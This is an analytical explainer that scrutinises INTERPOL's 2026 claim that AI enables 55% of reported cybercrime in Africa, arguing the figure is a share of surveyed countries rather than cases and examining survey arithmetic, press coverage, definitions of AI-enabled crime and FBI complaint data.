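# INTERPOL's claim that AI enables 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa

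## What INTERPOL published and what data it rests on

Cybercrime is crime against computers or crime carried out mainly through them, such as locking a hospital's files for ransom or using a text message to trick someone into revealing a mobile money PIN. On 3 August, INTERPOL (2026), the International Criminal Police Organization, announced its latest assessment of cybercrime in Africa, stating, "Artificial intelligence is enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". The announcement also put losses at USD 484 million, up from USD 192 million. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* restated the 55% as a share of "all reported digital crime" and attributed the data to INTERPOL's "36 member countries on the continent". INTERPOL has 54 African member countries, 36 of which answered a questionnaire.

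INTERPOL's announcement is based on its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), which is about 40 pages long and dated June. The report states that 55% of cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI "in some capacity". It sets no stricter test, so AI-enabled cybercrime here means any cybercrime in which the offender used an AI tool at some stage. Most of the tools the report describes are generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. One use of these tools is making deepfakes, which are synthetic images, recordings or videos that pass for a real person.

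### INTERPOL and its Africa desk

INTERPOL describes itself as an intergovernmental organisation that helps the police of 196 member countries share data on crimes and criminals. National police officials run a bureau in each country, and a secure network connects these bureaus to one another and to the secretariat in Lyon. The organisation has no law enforcement agents of its own, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and each country decides what effect to give its notices. Euronews' *What is Interpol?* (2018) adds that INTERPOL cannot arrest or detain anyone, so national police make the arrests it announces from its African operations. INTERPOL's statistics similarly depend on others, and it has no national count to pass on if nobody in a country counts cybercrimes.

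INTERPOL has only a small cybercrime staff of its own in Africa. In its *Spotlight Cybercrime Interview*, a regional officer describes five specialists covering all 54 countries from bureaus in Nairobi, Abidjan, Harare and Yaoundé. The Africa Cybercrime Operations Desk, which INTERPOL (2021) created with almost GBP 3 million of British money for the first two years, wrote the 2026 report. Annual threat assessments were planned from the start, and the 2026 edition is the fifth. The United Kingdom's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office still funds the work. INTERPOL's *AFJOC*, the project page for the desk's African Joint Operation against Cybercrime, names it as the donor of GBP 2.68 million for 2024 and 2025. The desk both describes the threat and runs the programme against it, and its report ends by recommending more money for cybercrime policing, though this doesn't make the findings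 suspect.

Five outside organisations supplied data. Fortinet and TrendAI sell security products. S2W monitors criminal forums on the dark web, the part of the internet accessible only with special software. Mastercard runs a payment network, and the Shadowserver Foundation is a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable systems. The list changes between editions. The previous edition (INTERPOL, 2025) credited Bi.Zone, Group-IB, Kaspersky and Trend Micro.

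The 2026 report carries a disclaimer that it "has not been formally edited" and that its content does not necessarily reflect the views of INTERPOL or its member countries. For Operation Serengeti 2.0, a police operation across Africa in 2025, the report gives 120 arrests, but the figure in the regional officer's interview is more than 1,200. The report seems to be missing a zero. Its total of "more than 1,500 arrests" for that year's four operations, which the August announcement repeats, seems to include the smaller number, which brings the sum to 1,605. With the larger number, the total would be nearly 2,700. An apparent tenfold error about INTERPOL's own operation is a reason to check the report's other figures.

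### Who answered the survey

The 55% comes from the member country survey, a questionnaire that INTERPOL put to 49 African member countries in 2025. Thirty-six answered, or 73%. The answers came from police agencies, national cybersecurity units and judicial authorities, and the report as a whole covers January to December 2025. Response was very uneven across the four regions:

| Region | Response rate | Whole numbers that fit |
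|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 63% | 5 of 8 |
| East Africa | 56% | 5 of 9 |
| Southern Africa | 85% | 11 of 13 |
| West Africa | 94% | 15 of 16 |

The figures in the last column are inferred from the percentages. They add up to the expected 36 answers, but to 46 countries asked instead of 49, and INTERPOL does not explain the missing three.

With 36 answers, each country accounts for 2.8 percentage points of the Africa-wide figure. In East Africa, one changed answer would move the regional figure by 20 points. West Africa supplied about 15 of the answers, and East and Central Africa together about 10, so a percentage for "Africa" reflects the west and south more than the east and centre. INTERPOL describes no weighting by population or caseload, which suggests that a small island state counts as much as Nigeria. The report does not list the countries that replied or the questions they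 were asked.

It also doesn't identify the 49 countries that received the survey. The five African countries left out are probably Algeria, Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia. The regional chapters cover Central, East, West and Southern Africa, but not North Africa. Shadowserver's chart of vulnerable systems names 27 countries and groups 22 others together, for a total of 49. None of the five is named, although Egypt and Morocco have some of the continent's largest online populations. INTERPOL also seems to group the five with the Middle East for operations. Its *201 arrests in first-of-its-kind cybercrime operation in MENA region* lists them all as participants in a Middle East and North Africa operation. If these five were left out, the 55% claim about Africa doesn't cover Egypt, which had the continent's second-highest number of ransomware detections in the 2025 edition.

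For the 2025 edition, 43 countries answered, compared with 36 for the 2026 edition. INTERPOL may have asked fewer countries, fewer may have replied, or both. Percentages can therefore change between editions because the respondents differ. INTERPOL put cybercrime above 30% of all crime in West and East Africa in 2025, and in West and Southern Africa in 2026. It links the change to the growing sophistication of criminal networks, but with perhaps five answers from the east and eleven from the south, a change of respondents might be enough to produce it.

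### Estimates, detections and borrowed figures

The report draws on estimates by officials, detections by security companies, and figures from published sources. It switches between them freely, often within a paragraph.

Many of the survey percentages are officials' estimates, and INTERPOL has restated some of them as facts. Onukwue (2025), in *Cybercrime threat rises in Africa as mobile banking grows*, reported that in the previous edition, 60% of West African respondents and more than 40% of East African respondents viewed cybercrime as more than 30% of all crime. INTERPOL's announcement of the same results said that cybercrime "accounts for more than 30 per cent of all reported crime" in both regions. The 2026 edition also gives more than 30% as the actual share of reported crime in West and Southern Africa, although its chart is labelled "perceived level". The chart's axis stops at 45%,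 so it seems that no answer was chosen by a majority of respondents in any region.

The estimates still have some value, because an officer who runs a cybercrime unit knows what kinds of complaints come in every week, and many countries may have no better source. Only 30% of the countries in the 2025 edition had an incident reporting system.

A detection is one event that a security company's software flags, such as a suspicious file or an infected machine contacting the server that controls it. Detections are not crimes reported to police or counts of victims, and one machine can generate many of them. A botnet is a network of infected devices under a criminal's control. Fortinet's research arm recorded 40.5 million botnet detections in 2025 in Cameroon, which has roughly 30 million people.

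The counts for ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays, show why detections cannot be used as crime rates. South Africa has 92% of TrendAI's ransomware detections in Africa. It may well suffer more such attacks than its neighbours, since it has a high concentration of data centres and many large companies to extort. But TrendAI can only detect ransomware where it has software or sensors, and those same companies are the most likely to buy security software. INTERPOL does not publish the number of protected devices in each country, so readers cannot convert the 92% into a rate. Cabo Verde ranks second with 16,997 detections, about three times Nigeria's 5,822, although Nigeria has several hundred times as many people. One badly infected network or one large customer in Cabo Verde could account for the difference.

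Comparing years is also risky. The 2025 edition listed 17,849 ransomware detections in South Africa for 2024, based on Trend Micro data. The 2026 edition gives no number for South Africa, but if Cabo Verde's 16,997 detections are 4% of the total, South Africa's 92% would be about 400,000. That would be more than a twentyfold rise in a year. A change in what the software counts seems a more likely explanation than a surge in attacks.

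The report takes some of its figures, including the USD 484 million in losses, from published sources. It cites these in more than 80 footnotes, which link to company reports, newspaper articles, government pages and a few Facebook posts. INTERPOL says it checked open-source material against police cases, but not every item appears to have been checked. The report dates an attack on the website of Nigeria's statistics bureau to 2025, but the article it cites is from 2024, and the announcement of the previous edition had already listed hacks of the bureau.

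Adding or comparing figures across the three kinds of data quickly leads to errors. Ransomware makes up 0.3% of TrendAI's malware detections in Africa and 28% of the "cyberthreat events" in Mastercard's data. In the police survey, ransomware and password-stealing banking malware together make up 7% of reported cases. All of these could be correct, because each is a share of something different. INTERPOL writes that it compared the survey with company data "to validate trends and eliminate reporting bias". The comparison can help validate trends, but it is hard to see how it eliminates reporting bias, since company data are themselves biased towards places with paying customers.

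### Crime types and regions

Online scams are the largest category in the survey's breakdown of reported cases for 2025, at 17%. They include phishing, which uses messages to trick people into giving up passwords, money or access. Identity theft and financial fraud make up 14%, as does a category that combines harassment with sextortion, which is blackmail by threat to publish intimate images, real or fabricated. Data breaches, in which outsiders obtain an organisation's stored records, account for 11%. Business email compromise (BEC), in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, accounts for 10%. Ransomware and banking malware make up 7%, attacks on critical infrastructure 6%, and illicit marketplaces and online human trafficking 5%. Floods of traffic that knock a service offline and the hijacking of computers to mine cryptocurrency account for 4% each. The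 remaining 8% is "other".

The chart gives no case numbers, and INTERPOL does not explain whether a country with 100,000 cases counts for more than one with 100. The categories also overlap. If a thief uses a phishing message to get a password and empty a bank account, the case could be recorded as a scam, identity theft or financial fraud, depending on the officer who takes the complaint. A year earlier, Onukwue reported phishing alone at a third of cybercrime incidents. Phishing is unlikely to have fallen by half in a year when INTERPOL describes it as spreading, so the categories or the respondents have probably changed.

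INTERPOL describes Southern Africa as the continent's most digitally advanced and most heavily targeted region, with attacks on the South African Weather Service and the Namibian company Paratus Telecom. Its regional numbers are less clear than this general description.

In East Africa the main problem is theft from mobile money accounts, which people hold and pay from on their phones. Thieves often use SIM swaps, taking over a victim's phone number to reach the accounts tied to it. A suspected ransomware attack also hit Uganda's electricity transmission company in August 2025.

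The chapter on Central Africa covers business email compromise (BEC) and romance scams, often in French, as well as synthetic identities. A synthetic identity is a false person built from real and invented personal data, often with a generated face or document. Criminals use these identities to pass Know Your Customer (KYC) checks, which a bank, lender or phone company makes to verify a person's identity before opening an account.

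West Africa has loan fraud, cryptocurrency fraud and scam centres, where many people carry out organised online fraud, some of them under coercion. Citing Microsoft, INTERPOL also calls West Africa the most active region for business email compromise (BEC). But a few pages later it prints TrendAI data in which 70% of BEC detections originate in South Africa and 29% in Nigeria. Microsoft and TrendAI see different customers' mail, and INTERPOL does not try to reconcile the two findings.

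All of these data cover only crime that was reported or that software detected. In the survey, 89% of respondents, which would be 32 of the 36, called underreporting a pervasive problem. INTERPOL gives that figure in its chapter on ransomware, so it may apply more to ransomware than to cybercrime in general. The reasons for underreporting are a lack of formal reporting channels, fear for the organisation's reputation, a lack of forensic capability, and doubt about what the law requires. INTERPOL counts only five countries with a short legal deadline for disclosing an incident: 24 hours in Ghana, and 72 hours in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Mauritius.

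Underreporting lowers the totals and probably also distorts the share of each type of crime. A bank has to explain missing money to somebody, but a teenager blackmailed with intimate pictures may tell nobody, and INTERPOL cites stigma as a reason sextortion goes unreported. It also suspects that Central Africa's low ransomware figures reflect underreporting more than a lack of attacks. Burkina Faso opened a public platform for reporting cybercrime in 2025, so its recorded cases may well rise in the next edition even if crime there does not.

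## What the 55% figure counts

The 55% figure comes from one sentence in the AI chapter of the 2026 report. INTERPOL writes that, according to the member country survey, 55% of cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI "in some capacity, 47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently". The figure doesn't appear in the foreword, executive summary or conclusion. The August announcement put it in the first sentence and dropped the words "occasionally" and "frequently".

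The 55% looks like a share of countries. About 20 of the 36 that answered the survey seem to have said that AI turned up in their cases "occasionally" or "frequently". Those words can describe how often a police force sees AI in the frauds it investigates, but not a single fraud, which either involved AI or didn't. Nobody can work out from the 55% what share of African cybercrime involved AI.

This reading is an inference from the list of possible answers, the arithmetic, and the way INTERPOL handles similar questions. The report doesn't reproduce the questionnaire, and the exact wording of the question could confirm or refute this reading.

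### From 36 answers to 55%

A chart on the same page, titled "Cybercrime cases observed utilizing AI technology", shows five possible answers: frequently, occasionally, rarely, never and not sure. This is a common scale for asking people how often they come across something. INTERPOL probably asked each country how often it had observed AI in cybercrime cases. If so, the headline came about in five steps:

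1. Each of the 36 countries chose one of the five answers.
2. Seventeen chose "occasionally", which is 47.2% of 36, and three chose "frequently", which is 8.3%.
3. INTERPOL rounded these to 47% and 8% and added them to get 55%.
4. The report presented the sum as a share of cybercrime cases.
5. The announcement presented it as the share of reported cybercrimes "across Africa" that AI is "enabling".

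The numbers fit the first three steps well. Out of 36 countries, 19 is 53% and 20 is 55.6%, which rounds to 56%. No whole number of countries rounds to 55%, so the figure probably comes from adding the rounded figures of 47% and 8%, though someone could also have dropped the decimal from 55.6%.

In the fourth step, the figure changes from a share of countries to a share of cases. To make that conversion, INTERPOL would need to know how many cases each country had and what fraction of them "occasionally" and "frequently" stood for, but the report gives neither. The two shares are equal only in special circumstances, for instance if all 36 countries had the same number of cases and AI featured in every case in the 20 countries and in none in the other 16.

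The fourth step also conflicts with the phrase "in some capacity". A country that answered "rarely" has still seen some cases involving AI, and a true count of AI cases would include them. The 55% leaves out every country that gave that answer.

The fifth step extends the result to countries that didn't answer. The 20 countries that saw AI at least occasionally are 37% of INTERPOL's 54 African members. If all 18 countries that didn't answer also saw it that often, the share would be 70%. "Enabling" is also a stronger word than "involved". A fraudster who asks a chatbot to correct the French in a romance scam has used AI, but would probably have run the scam without it.

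INTERPOL's wording may be based on case data that it didn't publish. The people who wrote the sentence had the questionnaire and the answers, and they used the word "cases" in both the text and the chart's title. But the report doesn't mention a count of AI cases in any country. A weaker defence of the wording is to read "occasionally" as a description of each case, so that AI played a small part in 47% of cases and a large part in 8%, but it's hard to see what "rarely" would then mean for a single case.

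### Checking the survey's other percentages

If each of 36 countries gives one answer, only 37 whole percentages are possible between 0% and 100%. Nearly all the percentages that INTERPOL attributes to countries, agencies or respondents in the 2026 survey are among them. A selection:

| Survey result | Published figure | Countries out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported mobile money fraud | 97% | 35 |
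| Lacked sufficient digital forensics tools | 94% | 34 |
| Had dedicated cybercrime laws | 83% | 30 |
| Reported scam centres | 72% | 26 |
| Rated their legal framework satisfactory or better | 61% | 22 |
| Saw AI in cases "occasionally" | 47% | 17 |
| Used AI for threat detection | 33% | 12 |
| Used AI for digital forensics and open-source research | 31% | 11 |
| Saw AI in cases "frequently" | 8% | 3 |

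The last column is calculated from the percentages. One percentage, the 66% of agencies that said ransomware victims could not recover their files, doesn't quite fit. Twenty-four out of 36 is 66.7%, which rounds to 67%, so someone may have cut off the decimals instead of rounding.

The survey's breakdown of reported cases by type, by contrast, includes shares of 4%, 5%, 7% and 10%, none of which 36 single answers can produce. INTERPOL must have calculated that breakdown on some other base, perhaps actual cases or all the boxes that respondents ticked. The AI figures do fit a base of 36 countries, but that doesn't prove INTERPOL used it, because two percentages picked at random would both fit about one time in seven. The fit adds some weight to the stronger evidence, the list of answers.

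INTERPOL also used a scale of words when it asked countries about scam centres, and it published the full results for that question. Three countries called scam centres "extremely present", six "very", twelve "moderately" and five "slightly". Six said "not present at all" and four had no information. The first four groups add up to 26 countries, or 72%. INTERPOL correctly describes this as the share of countries that reported the presence of scam centres, not the share of online scams that scam centres committed.

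Reported the same way, the AI result would be that 55% of surveyed countries saw AI in cybercrime cases at least occasionally. The two figures also have different cut-offs, since the 72% includes countries where scam centres are only "slightly present", while the AI figure excludes countries that answered "rarely". Without the "slightly present" group, the scam-centre figure would be 58%.

INTERPOL seems to have made the same change of unit elsewhere in the report as with the 55% figure. It writes that 8% of intelligence analysts have advanced AI expertise and that 22% of digital forensic units have a working knowledge of AI-driven threats. These percentages correspond to three and eight countries out of 36. INTERPOL describes a survey of countries, so the 8% more likely means that three countries rated their analysts as advanced. The share of analysts would also depend on how many each country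 employs.

INTERPOL's announcements have also mixed shares of countries with shares of crimes before. In the June 2025 announcement that turned respondents' views into a share of reported crime, INTERPOL also wrote that two-thirds of surveyed countries put cybercrime at a medium-to-high share of all crime, "rising to 30 per cent in Western and Eastern Africa". The sentence switches from a share of countries to a share of crimes, which is why the figure appears to "rise" from 67% to 30%.

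A clearer example is from June 2026, when INTERPOL (2026) announced its assessment for Asia and the South Pacific. According to the text, more than half of the countries surveyed reported that cybercrime made up 30% of all crimes recorded nationally. The line under the headline applies the figure to the whole region: "Cybercrime accounts for over 30 per cent of all recorded crime". Both statements are on the same page, so readers can compare them directly. The regional share could be much lower than 30% even if slightly more than half the countries reported that share, for example if the most populous countries were in the other half.

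### An example with invented numbers

Suppose each of the 36 countries recorded 1,000 cybercrime cases in 2025, or 36,000 in all. Seventeen countries answered "occasionally", three answered "frequently", and sixteen gave other answers.

Suppose first that "occasionally" means 5% of cases, "frequently" means 40%, and the other sixteen countries had no AI cases. With 1,000 cases per country, the seventeen "occasionally" countries have 50 AI cases each, or 850 in total. The three "frequently" countries have 400 each, or 1,200 in total. AI therefore features in 2,050 of 36,000 cases, or about 6%.

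If respondents instead used "occasionally" to mean 30% of cases and "frequently" to mean 80%, and AI also featured in 5% of cases in the other sixteen countries, the three groups would have 5,100, 2,400 and 800 AI cases. That is 8,300 in total, or about 23% of all cases. The survey answers and the 55% figure would both stay the same.

Even the second result is less than half the headline figure. To reach 55%, the 36 countries would need a total of 19,800 AI cases. If AI were involved in every case in the three "frequently" countries and in 5% of cases in the sixteen countries in neither group, the seventeen "occasionally" countries would still need it in 94% of their cases, far more than "occasionally" suggests.

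Equal caseloads are unrealistic, since Nigeria presumably handles far more cybercrime than Seychelles. The next table changes the caseloads but keeps the same answers. The "low" column uses the first set of meanings (5%, 40% and zero), and the "high" column uses the second (30%, 80% and 5%).

| Invented caseloads | AI share, low | AI share, high |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases in every country | 6% | 23% |
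| 10,000 in each "frequently" country, 1,000 elsewhere | 20% | 47% |
| 10,000 in each of three countries that answered neither "occasionally" nor "frequently", 1,000 elsewhere | 3% | 15% |

So the same survey answers are compatible with AI being involved in 3% of cases or in 47%, and more extreme assumptions would widen the range. The second row is the most favourable to INTERPOL. If the three countries that see AI frequently also have very large caseloads, the true share might be near 55%, but this would be a coincidence. INTERPOL doesn't name these countries.

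The answer options are also imprecise. Two officers who each see one deepfake case a month might both answer "occasionally", even if that case is a tenth of the caseload in a small country and a tiny fraction of it in a large one. There is also no fixed line between "rarely" and "occasionally". If two of the 20 countries had chosen "rarely", the result would have been 18 out of 36, and INTERPOL could not have written "more than half" in its headline.

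### What the answers do establish

The survey result is still useful because, if the inference is right, authorities in 20 African countries told INTERPOL that they see AI in cybercrime cases at least occasionally. The 20 can't all be in one region, because West Africa, which sent the most replies, sent only about 15. They must also include more than South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and a few other large digital economies. Countries that answered "rarely" have seen AI in cases too, so the total that have seen it may well be higher than 20.

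For some purposes, a count of countries is more useful than a share of cases. INTERPOL's Africa desk trains investigators and needs to know where they are likely to encounter AI-generated evidence. Twenty countries already encounter it, which is a good argument for wide training whether it appears in 5% or 50% of their cases. The answers also come from national authorities that handle the cases, while much of the other evidence on AI-enabled crime comes from companies that sell protection against it.

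The true share of cases could also be higher than 55%. Police often can't tell whether a chatbot wrote a phishing message, so respondents may be missing a lot of AI use. By 2025 free tools could write fluent messages in English, French and Portuguese, and criminals had good reason to use them. It wouldn't be very surprising if most scam messages in Africa involved AI. But the survey didn't measure how messages were written, and a respondent who had never noticed AI could only answer "never" or "not sure".

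The answers give much less support to the report's description of AI as "the core operational driver of cybercrime in Africa". Only about three of the 36 countries chose "frequently", while 17 chose "occasionally". INTERPOL says in the introduction that it "does not speculate beyond the data provided", but calling AI the core driver goes well beyond these data. So does the statement that criminals use AI to automate every stage of an attack, since AI tools could exist for every stage and still appear in a small minority of cases.

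### The claim of a "dramatic increase"

INTERPOL says the 55% "represents a dramatic increase from previous years", but its 2026 report gives no earlier figure for AI use, so readers can't tell what it increased from. The report does give earlier figures alongside the new ones for several other subjects, including financial losses and the number of victims.

INTERPOL led its June 2025 announcement with three findings: cybercrime's share of all crime, the most reported threats, and the need for more policing capacity. None of the three was the share of cases involving AI. The 2025 survey may still have included a question about AI, but its results could be compared with the 55% figure only if INTERPOL had asked the same question with the same answer choices.

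The countries would also have to be similar, and the number that answered fell from 43 to 36 between the two editions. If INTERPOL had asked the 43 countries the same question and 20 had said they saw AI at least occasionally, the result would have been 47%. If seven of the other 23 had then dropped out, it would have risen to 56% without any country changing its answer.

Another result in the report suggests that comparisons between editions are unreliable. INTERPOL writes that 44% of countries report "significant or some improvement" in working with private companies, down from 89% in earlier assessments. It seems unlikely that progress halved so quickly. It seems more likely that the question or the respondents changed, and either change could affect an AI figure in the same way.

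The AI chapter contains one growth figure. Citing the identity-checking company Smile ID, INTERPOL says that deepfake incidents in Africa rose sevenfold between the second and fourth quarters of 2024. This may show that attempts to fool identity checks grew quickly during 2024, but it can't serve as the missing baseline for cybercrime in general, because deepfakes are only one use of AI and the period ended before the survey's year began.

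Criminals probably used AI more in 2025 than in 2023 or 2024, because the tools became better, cheaper and easier to find. Police also heard much more about AI over those years and may have become quicker to suspect it. A rise in the number of officers who answer "occasionally" could reflect either change. To tell the two apart, INTERPOL would need to ask the same countries the same question each year, and preferably ask them to check a sample of their case files.

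### How the wording changed in the press

The headline of INTERPOL's announcement says that AI is "linked to" more than half of cybercrime in Africa, but the first sentence says that AI is "enabling" 55% of reported cybercrimes. News outlets then used their own verbs, most of them stronger than the report's "involved".

INTERPOL did not present 55% as a minimum or a maximum, but news coverage did both. *INTERPOL report finds AI linked to over half of cybercrime in Africa* (2026), from the legal news service JURIST, keeps "linked to" in its headline but says in the text that AI "now drives over 55 percent of cybercrime". Two days later, Small Wars Journal's *Interpol Releases Report on AI Cybercrime in Africa* (2026) put the figure at "up to 55%".

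The broadcaster Africanews (2026) said that AI was "powering" more than half of reported cybercrime and that the 55% referred to cases "recorded across the continent". That phrase suggests a continental register of cases, which doesn't exist. The Malaysian newspaper The Star presented the figure as research in *AI now fuels over half of Africa's cybercrime, study finds* (2026), though it mentioned that the report surveyed 36 countries. Infosecurity Magazine went further than most by using the phrase "accounts for", which implies that AI-driven crime is a separate category making up 55% of the total.

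The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, used "fuels" in its headline, *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million*, and repeated the claim of a "dramatic increase" in the article. A week after the announcement, Semafor still reported in *AI boosting cybercrime in Africa, warns Interpol* (2026) that AI "enabled 55% of reported cybercrimes across the continent".

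Two technology sites kept closer to the source. ITWeb Africa's *AI transforms Africa’s cybercrime economy* applies the 55% to cybercrimes "reported by surveyed African countries", which at least limits the claim to the countries that answered. The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote in *Interpol says AI has become the "core operational driver of cybercrime" across Africa* that AI "is involved in" 55% of reported cybercrimes, and included an INTERPOL chart of observed cases involving AI. Both sites still led with the figure as a share of crimes.

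Reporters don't deserve most of the blame. The announcement they received gave a share of crimes and left out the word "occasionally", which first appears on page 24 of the report. When the 2025 edition came out, though, Onukwue read it closely enough to correctly report the regional results as respondents' views. Even that article attributed another survey result to more than two-thirds of INTERPOL's 54 African members, when only 43 had answered.

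The claim also appears in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which people may use to track harm from AI. *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026), the monitor's entry, includes a summary labelled as AI-generated. The summary attributes USD 484 million in losses to criminals' use of AI, but INTERPOL gives that amount for all reported cybercrime losses and names AI-facilitated scams as only one of the main causes of the rise.

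## What makes a cybercrime AI-enabled

INTERPOL's phrase for AI involvement, "in some capacity", covers both a fraudster who asks a chatbot to fix a spelling mistake and one who clones a finance director's voice to order a payment. People use the label "AI-enabled" for at least four different situations:

- The offender used AI at some stage.
- AI helped, by making the crime cheaper, faster or more convincing.
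- AI was necessary, and the offender could not have committed the crime without it.
- AI was the bait. The offender promised victims an AI product, such as a robot that trades cryptocurrency, which may not have existed.

If a crime required AI, then AI also helped, and if AI helped, the offender used it. Counting the crimes in which offenders used AI should therefore give the largest number of the three, and counting the crimes that required it should give the smallest. Crimes that offer AI as bait are a separate category, since a swindler can advertise a trading robot with only a website.

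INTERPOL's phrase can describe any crime in which AI was used, but many readers will take "enabling" to mean that the crime couldn't have happened without AI. The AI-generated entry in the OECD monitor comes close to saying this when it calls the harms "directly linked to the use and misuse of AI systems by criminals".

Whether AI was necessary depends on whether we hold the offender's resources and the scale of the crime fixed. Suppose a fraudster who speaks only English uses a chatbot to court victims in French. Romance fraud in French doesn't need AI, because a French-speaking accomplice could do the same work, but this fraudster may not have had one. A gang that uses chatbots to hold 5,000 conversations at once could have held 50 by hand, so it needed AI to reach so many victims but not to commit fraud. The most workable test is probably whether the offender, with the skills, money and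 partners available at the time, could have committed the same crime without AI.

The definition also has to specify what counts as "AI". Translation websites have used neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, for about a decade. Social media companies use machine learning to decide who sees an advert, so a fraudster who buys adverts benefits from AI without opening an AI tool. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's annual cybercrime assessment, describes advertising on very large platforms as a significant enabler of cryptocurrency investment fraud. If "in some capacity" includes the platform's own software, a large part of online fraud automatically counts as AI-enabled.

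### Hard cases

When an offender uses a chatbot to correct a scam email, the AI helps only if the original mistakes would have put the victim off. Some victims would have paid anyway, and mistakes can save a scammer time by driving away sceptical people early. AI was clearly not necessary for this scam, but the broad definition counts it the same as one that uses a cloned voice.

A machine-translated French lure is harder to classify, because the translation may have been necessary for a sender who knows no French but would only have saved a fluent speaker a few minutes. Both could send exactly the same message, so an officer who has only the message can't tell which kind of sender it came from.

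The use of AI is easier to see in a deepfake investment advert. INTERPOL describes one in Uganda, where a fake video of a prominent public figure promoted a fraudulent scheme that cost victims more than USD 2 million. The video probably helped, because a moving, speaking face is more persuasive than a photograph with an invented quotation, but it was probably not necessary. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people have manipulated video and audio "similarly for decades", and fraudsters were faking celebrity endorsements long before deepfakes. Investigators could find out how much AI helped by comparing the responses to adverts with and without the fake video, if the platform still has those figures.

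The CryptoBridge Exchange, or CBEX, was an investment fraud in which AI may have been only a selling point. INTERPOL writes that CBEX falsely claimed to have a US licence to defraud African investors, and doesn't mention any use of AI by its operators. But the Jakarta Post article it cites has "AI-hyped Ponzi scheme" in its title. A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with the deposits of later ones, so its operators don't need to trade at all, let alone with AI. They may have used a chatbot to write their adverts, but that would need separate evidence.

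INTERPOL describes two frauds, "Optcoin" and "AfriQuantumX", that used deepfake videos of national leaders and influencers to promote fake AI trading platforms. The fraudsters used AI to make the videos and the promise of AI trading to attract victims, so a case form needs a separate box for each of these roles.

One argument for counting bait as well is that public excitement about AI makes impossible returns sound believable, and consumers need warnings about that. But bait is not evidence of what tools criminals have, and training in deepfake detection would not help an officer investigate a Ponzi scheme. If a survey respondent counts CBEX as an AI case, the result will overstate how much criminals use AI.

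### How an investigator could know

Proof that an offender used AI usually has to come from the offender's side, because the victim sees only the result.

Seized phones and computers are often the best source of evidence of AI use. An examiner can look for chatbot conversations, image generators, voice-cloning apps and payments for them. A chatbot app alone proves little, since millions of honest people have one. A match between the suspect's phone and the victim's is much stronger evidence, for example if the victim received a message that repeats, word for word, an answer the suspect got from a chatbot a few minutes earlier. Members of a fraud team may also discuss their tools in group chats.

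In Operation Red Card 2.0, police in 16 African countries made 651 arrests and seized 2,341 devices between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. But nearly all the countries in INTERPOL's survey said they lacked sufficient forensic tools, so many seized devices may never be fully examined.

The companies that run AI services may also have the account holder's contact and payment details, internet addresses and the conversations themselves. To get these records, police have to identify the company and make a legal request, often across a border, before the company deletes the data. Europol writes that the data investigators want from online services are often gone by the time they ask. An AI model that runs on the offender's own computer leaves no company records. But Europol also cites industry intelligence that criminals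 frequently use public models whose safeguards they have bypassed, so in many cases a company should have had records at some point.

AI companies sometimes detect AI-enabled cybercrime themselves. Mugglehead, a business news site, mentions a hacker who used Anthropic's model Claude to steal data from dozens of victims, and a report on AI-powered cybercrime that Anthropic published in August 2025. Such a disclosure can be very good evidence about one offender, but it can't show what share of all cybercrime uses AI, because each company sees only its own users.

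Police can use media forensics to examine images, sound and video. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lip movements don't match the voice, or a cough is audible but not visible. Examiners prefer the original file, because messaging apps compress videos and often remove information about where they came from. Asking the person who appears in the video also helps. A denial can show that the video is fake, but not that someone used AI to make it, since an editor could have put a new voice over old footage. Proving that a video is a deepfake doesn't identify who made it either, because the fraudster may have bought it or copied it from another scam.

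In a confession, an offender can explain why they used AI and what they would have done without it, which may be the only direct evidence that AI was necessary. Suspects may exaggerate their skills or say what they think the police want to hear, so investigators need to check the confession against devices and payments. Bait is much easier to prove, because the victim's screenshots of the advert are usually enough.

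The text of a message rarely shows whether AI wrote it. People can write fluent scams without AI, and a chatbot will add spelling mistakes if asked. Many scam messages are only a sentence or two long, which leaves little to analyse. Fraudsters also copy templates from one another, so a person may have repeatedly pasted an AI-written message by hand, or a chatbot may have lightly edited an older template written by a person.

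Software that claims to recognise AI text doesn't solve this, because an investigator can't tell how far to trust its flags without already knowing roughly how common AI-written scams are. Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-written messages and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 100 out of 1,000 scam messages, the detector flags 80 of them and 90 of the other 900, so more than half of its flags are wrong. If AI wrote 600, the detector flags 480 correctly and 40 wrongly, so about 92% of its flags are right.

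### The FBI's count of complaints

The FBI counts individual complaints, which makes its figure easier to interpret than INTERPOL's 55%. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and tagged 22,364 of them, or 2.2%, as "AI Related". The tagged complaints account for USD 893 million of the USD 20.9 billion in reported losses, or 4.3%. The FBI has no comparable figures for 2023 or 2024, so its data can't yet show a trend.

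A complaint gets the tag if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)", which is a very loose definition. On a page of state figures, IC3 describes tags of this kind more strictly, as relating to "the medium or tool used to facilitate the crime". People could mention AI in their complaints because they heard a cloned voice, merely suspected a chatbot or lost money to a fake trading robot, so the tag covers both crimes committed with AI and scams that used the promise of AI to attract victims.

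The share of complaints with the tag varies a great deal by crime type:

| Crime type | All complaints | Tagged "AI Related" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise (BEC) | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
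| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

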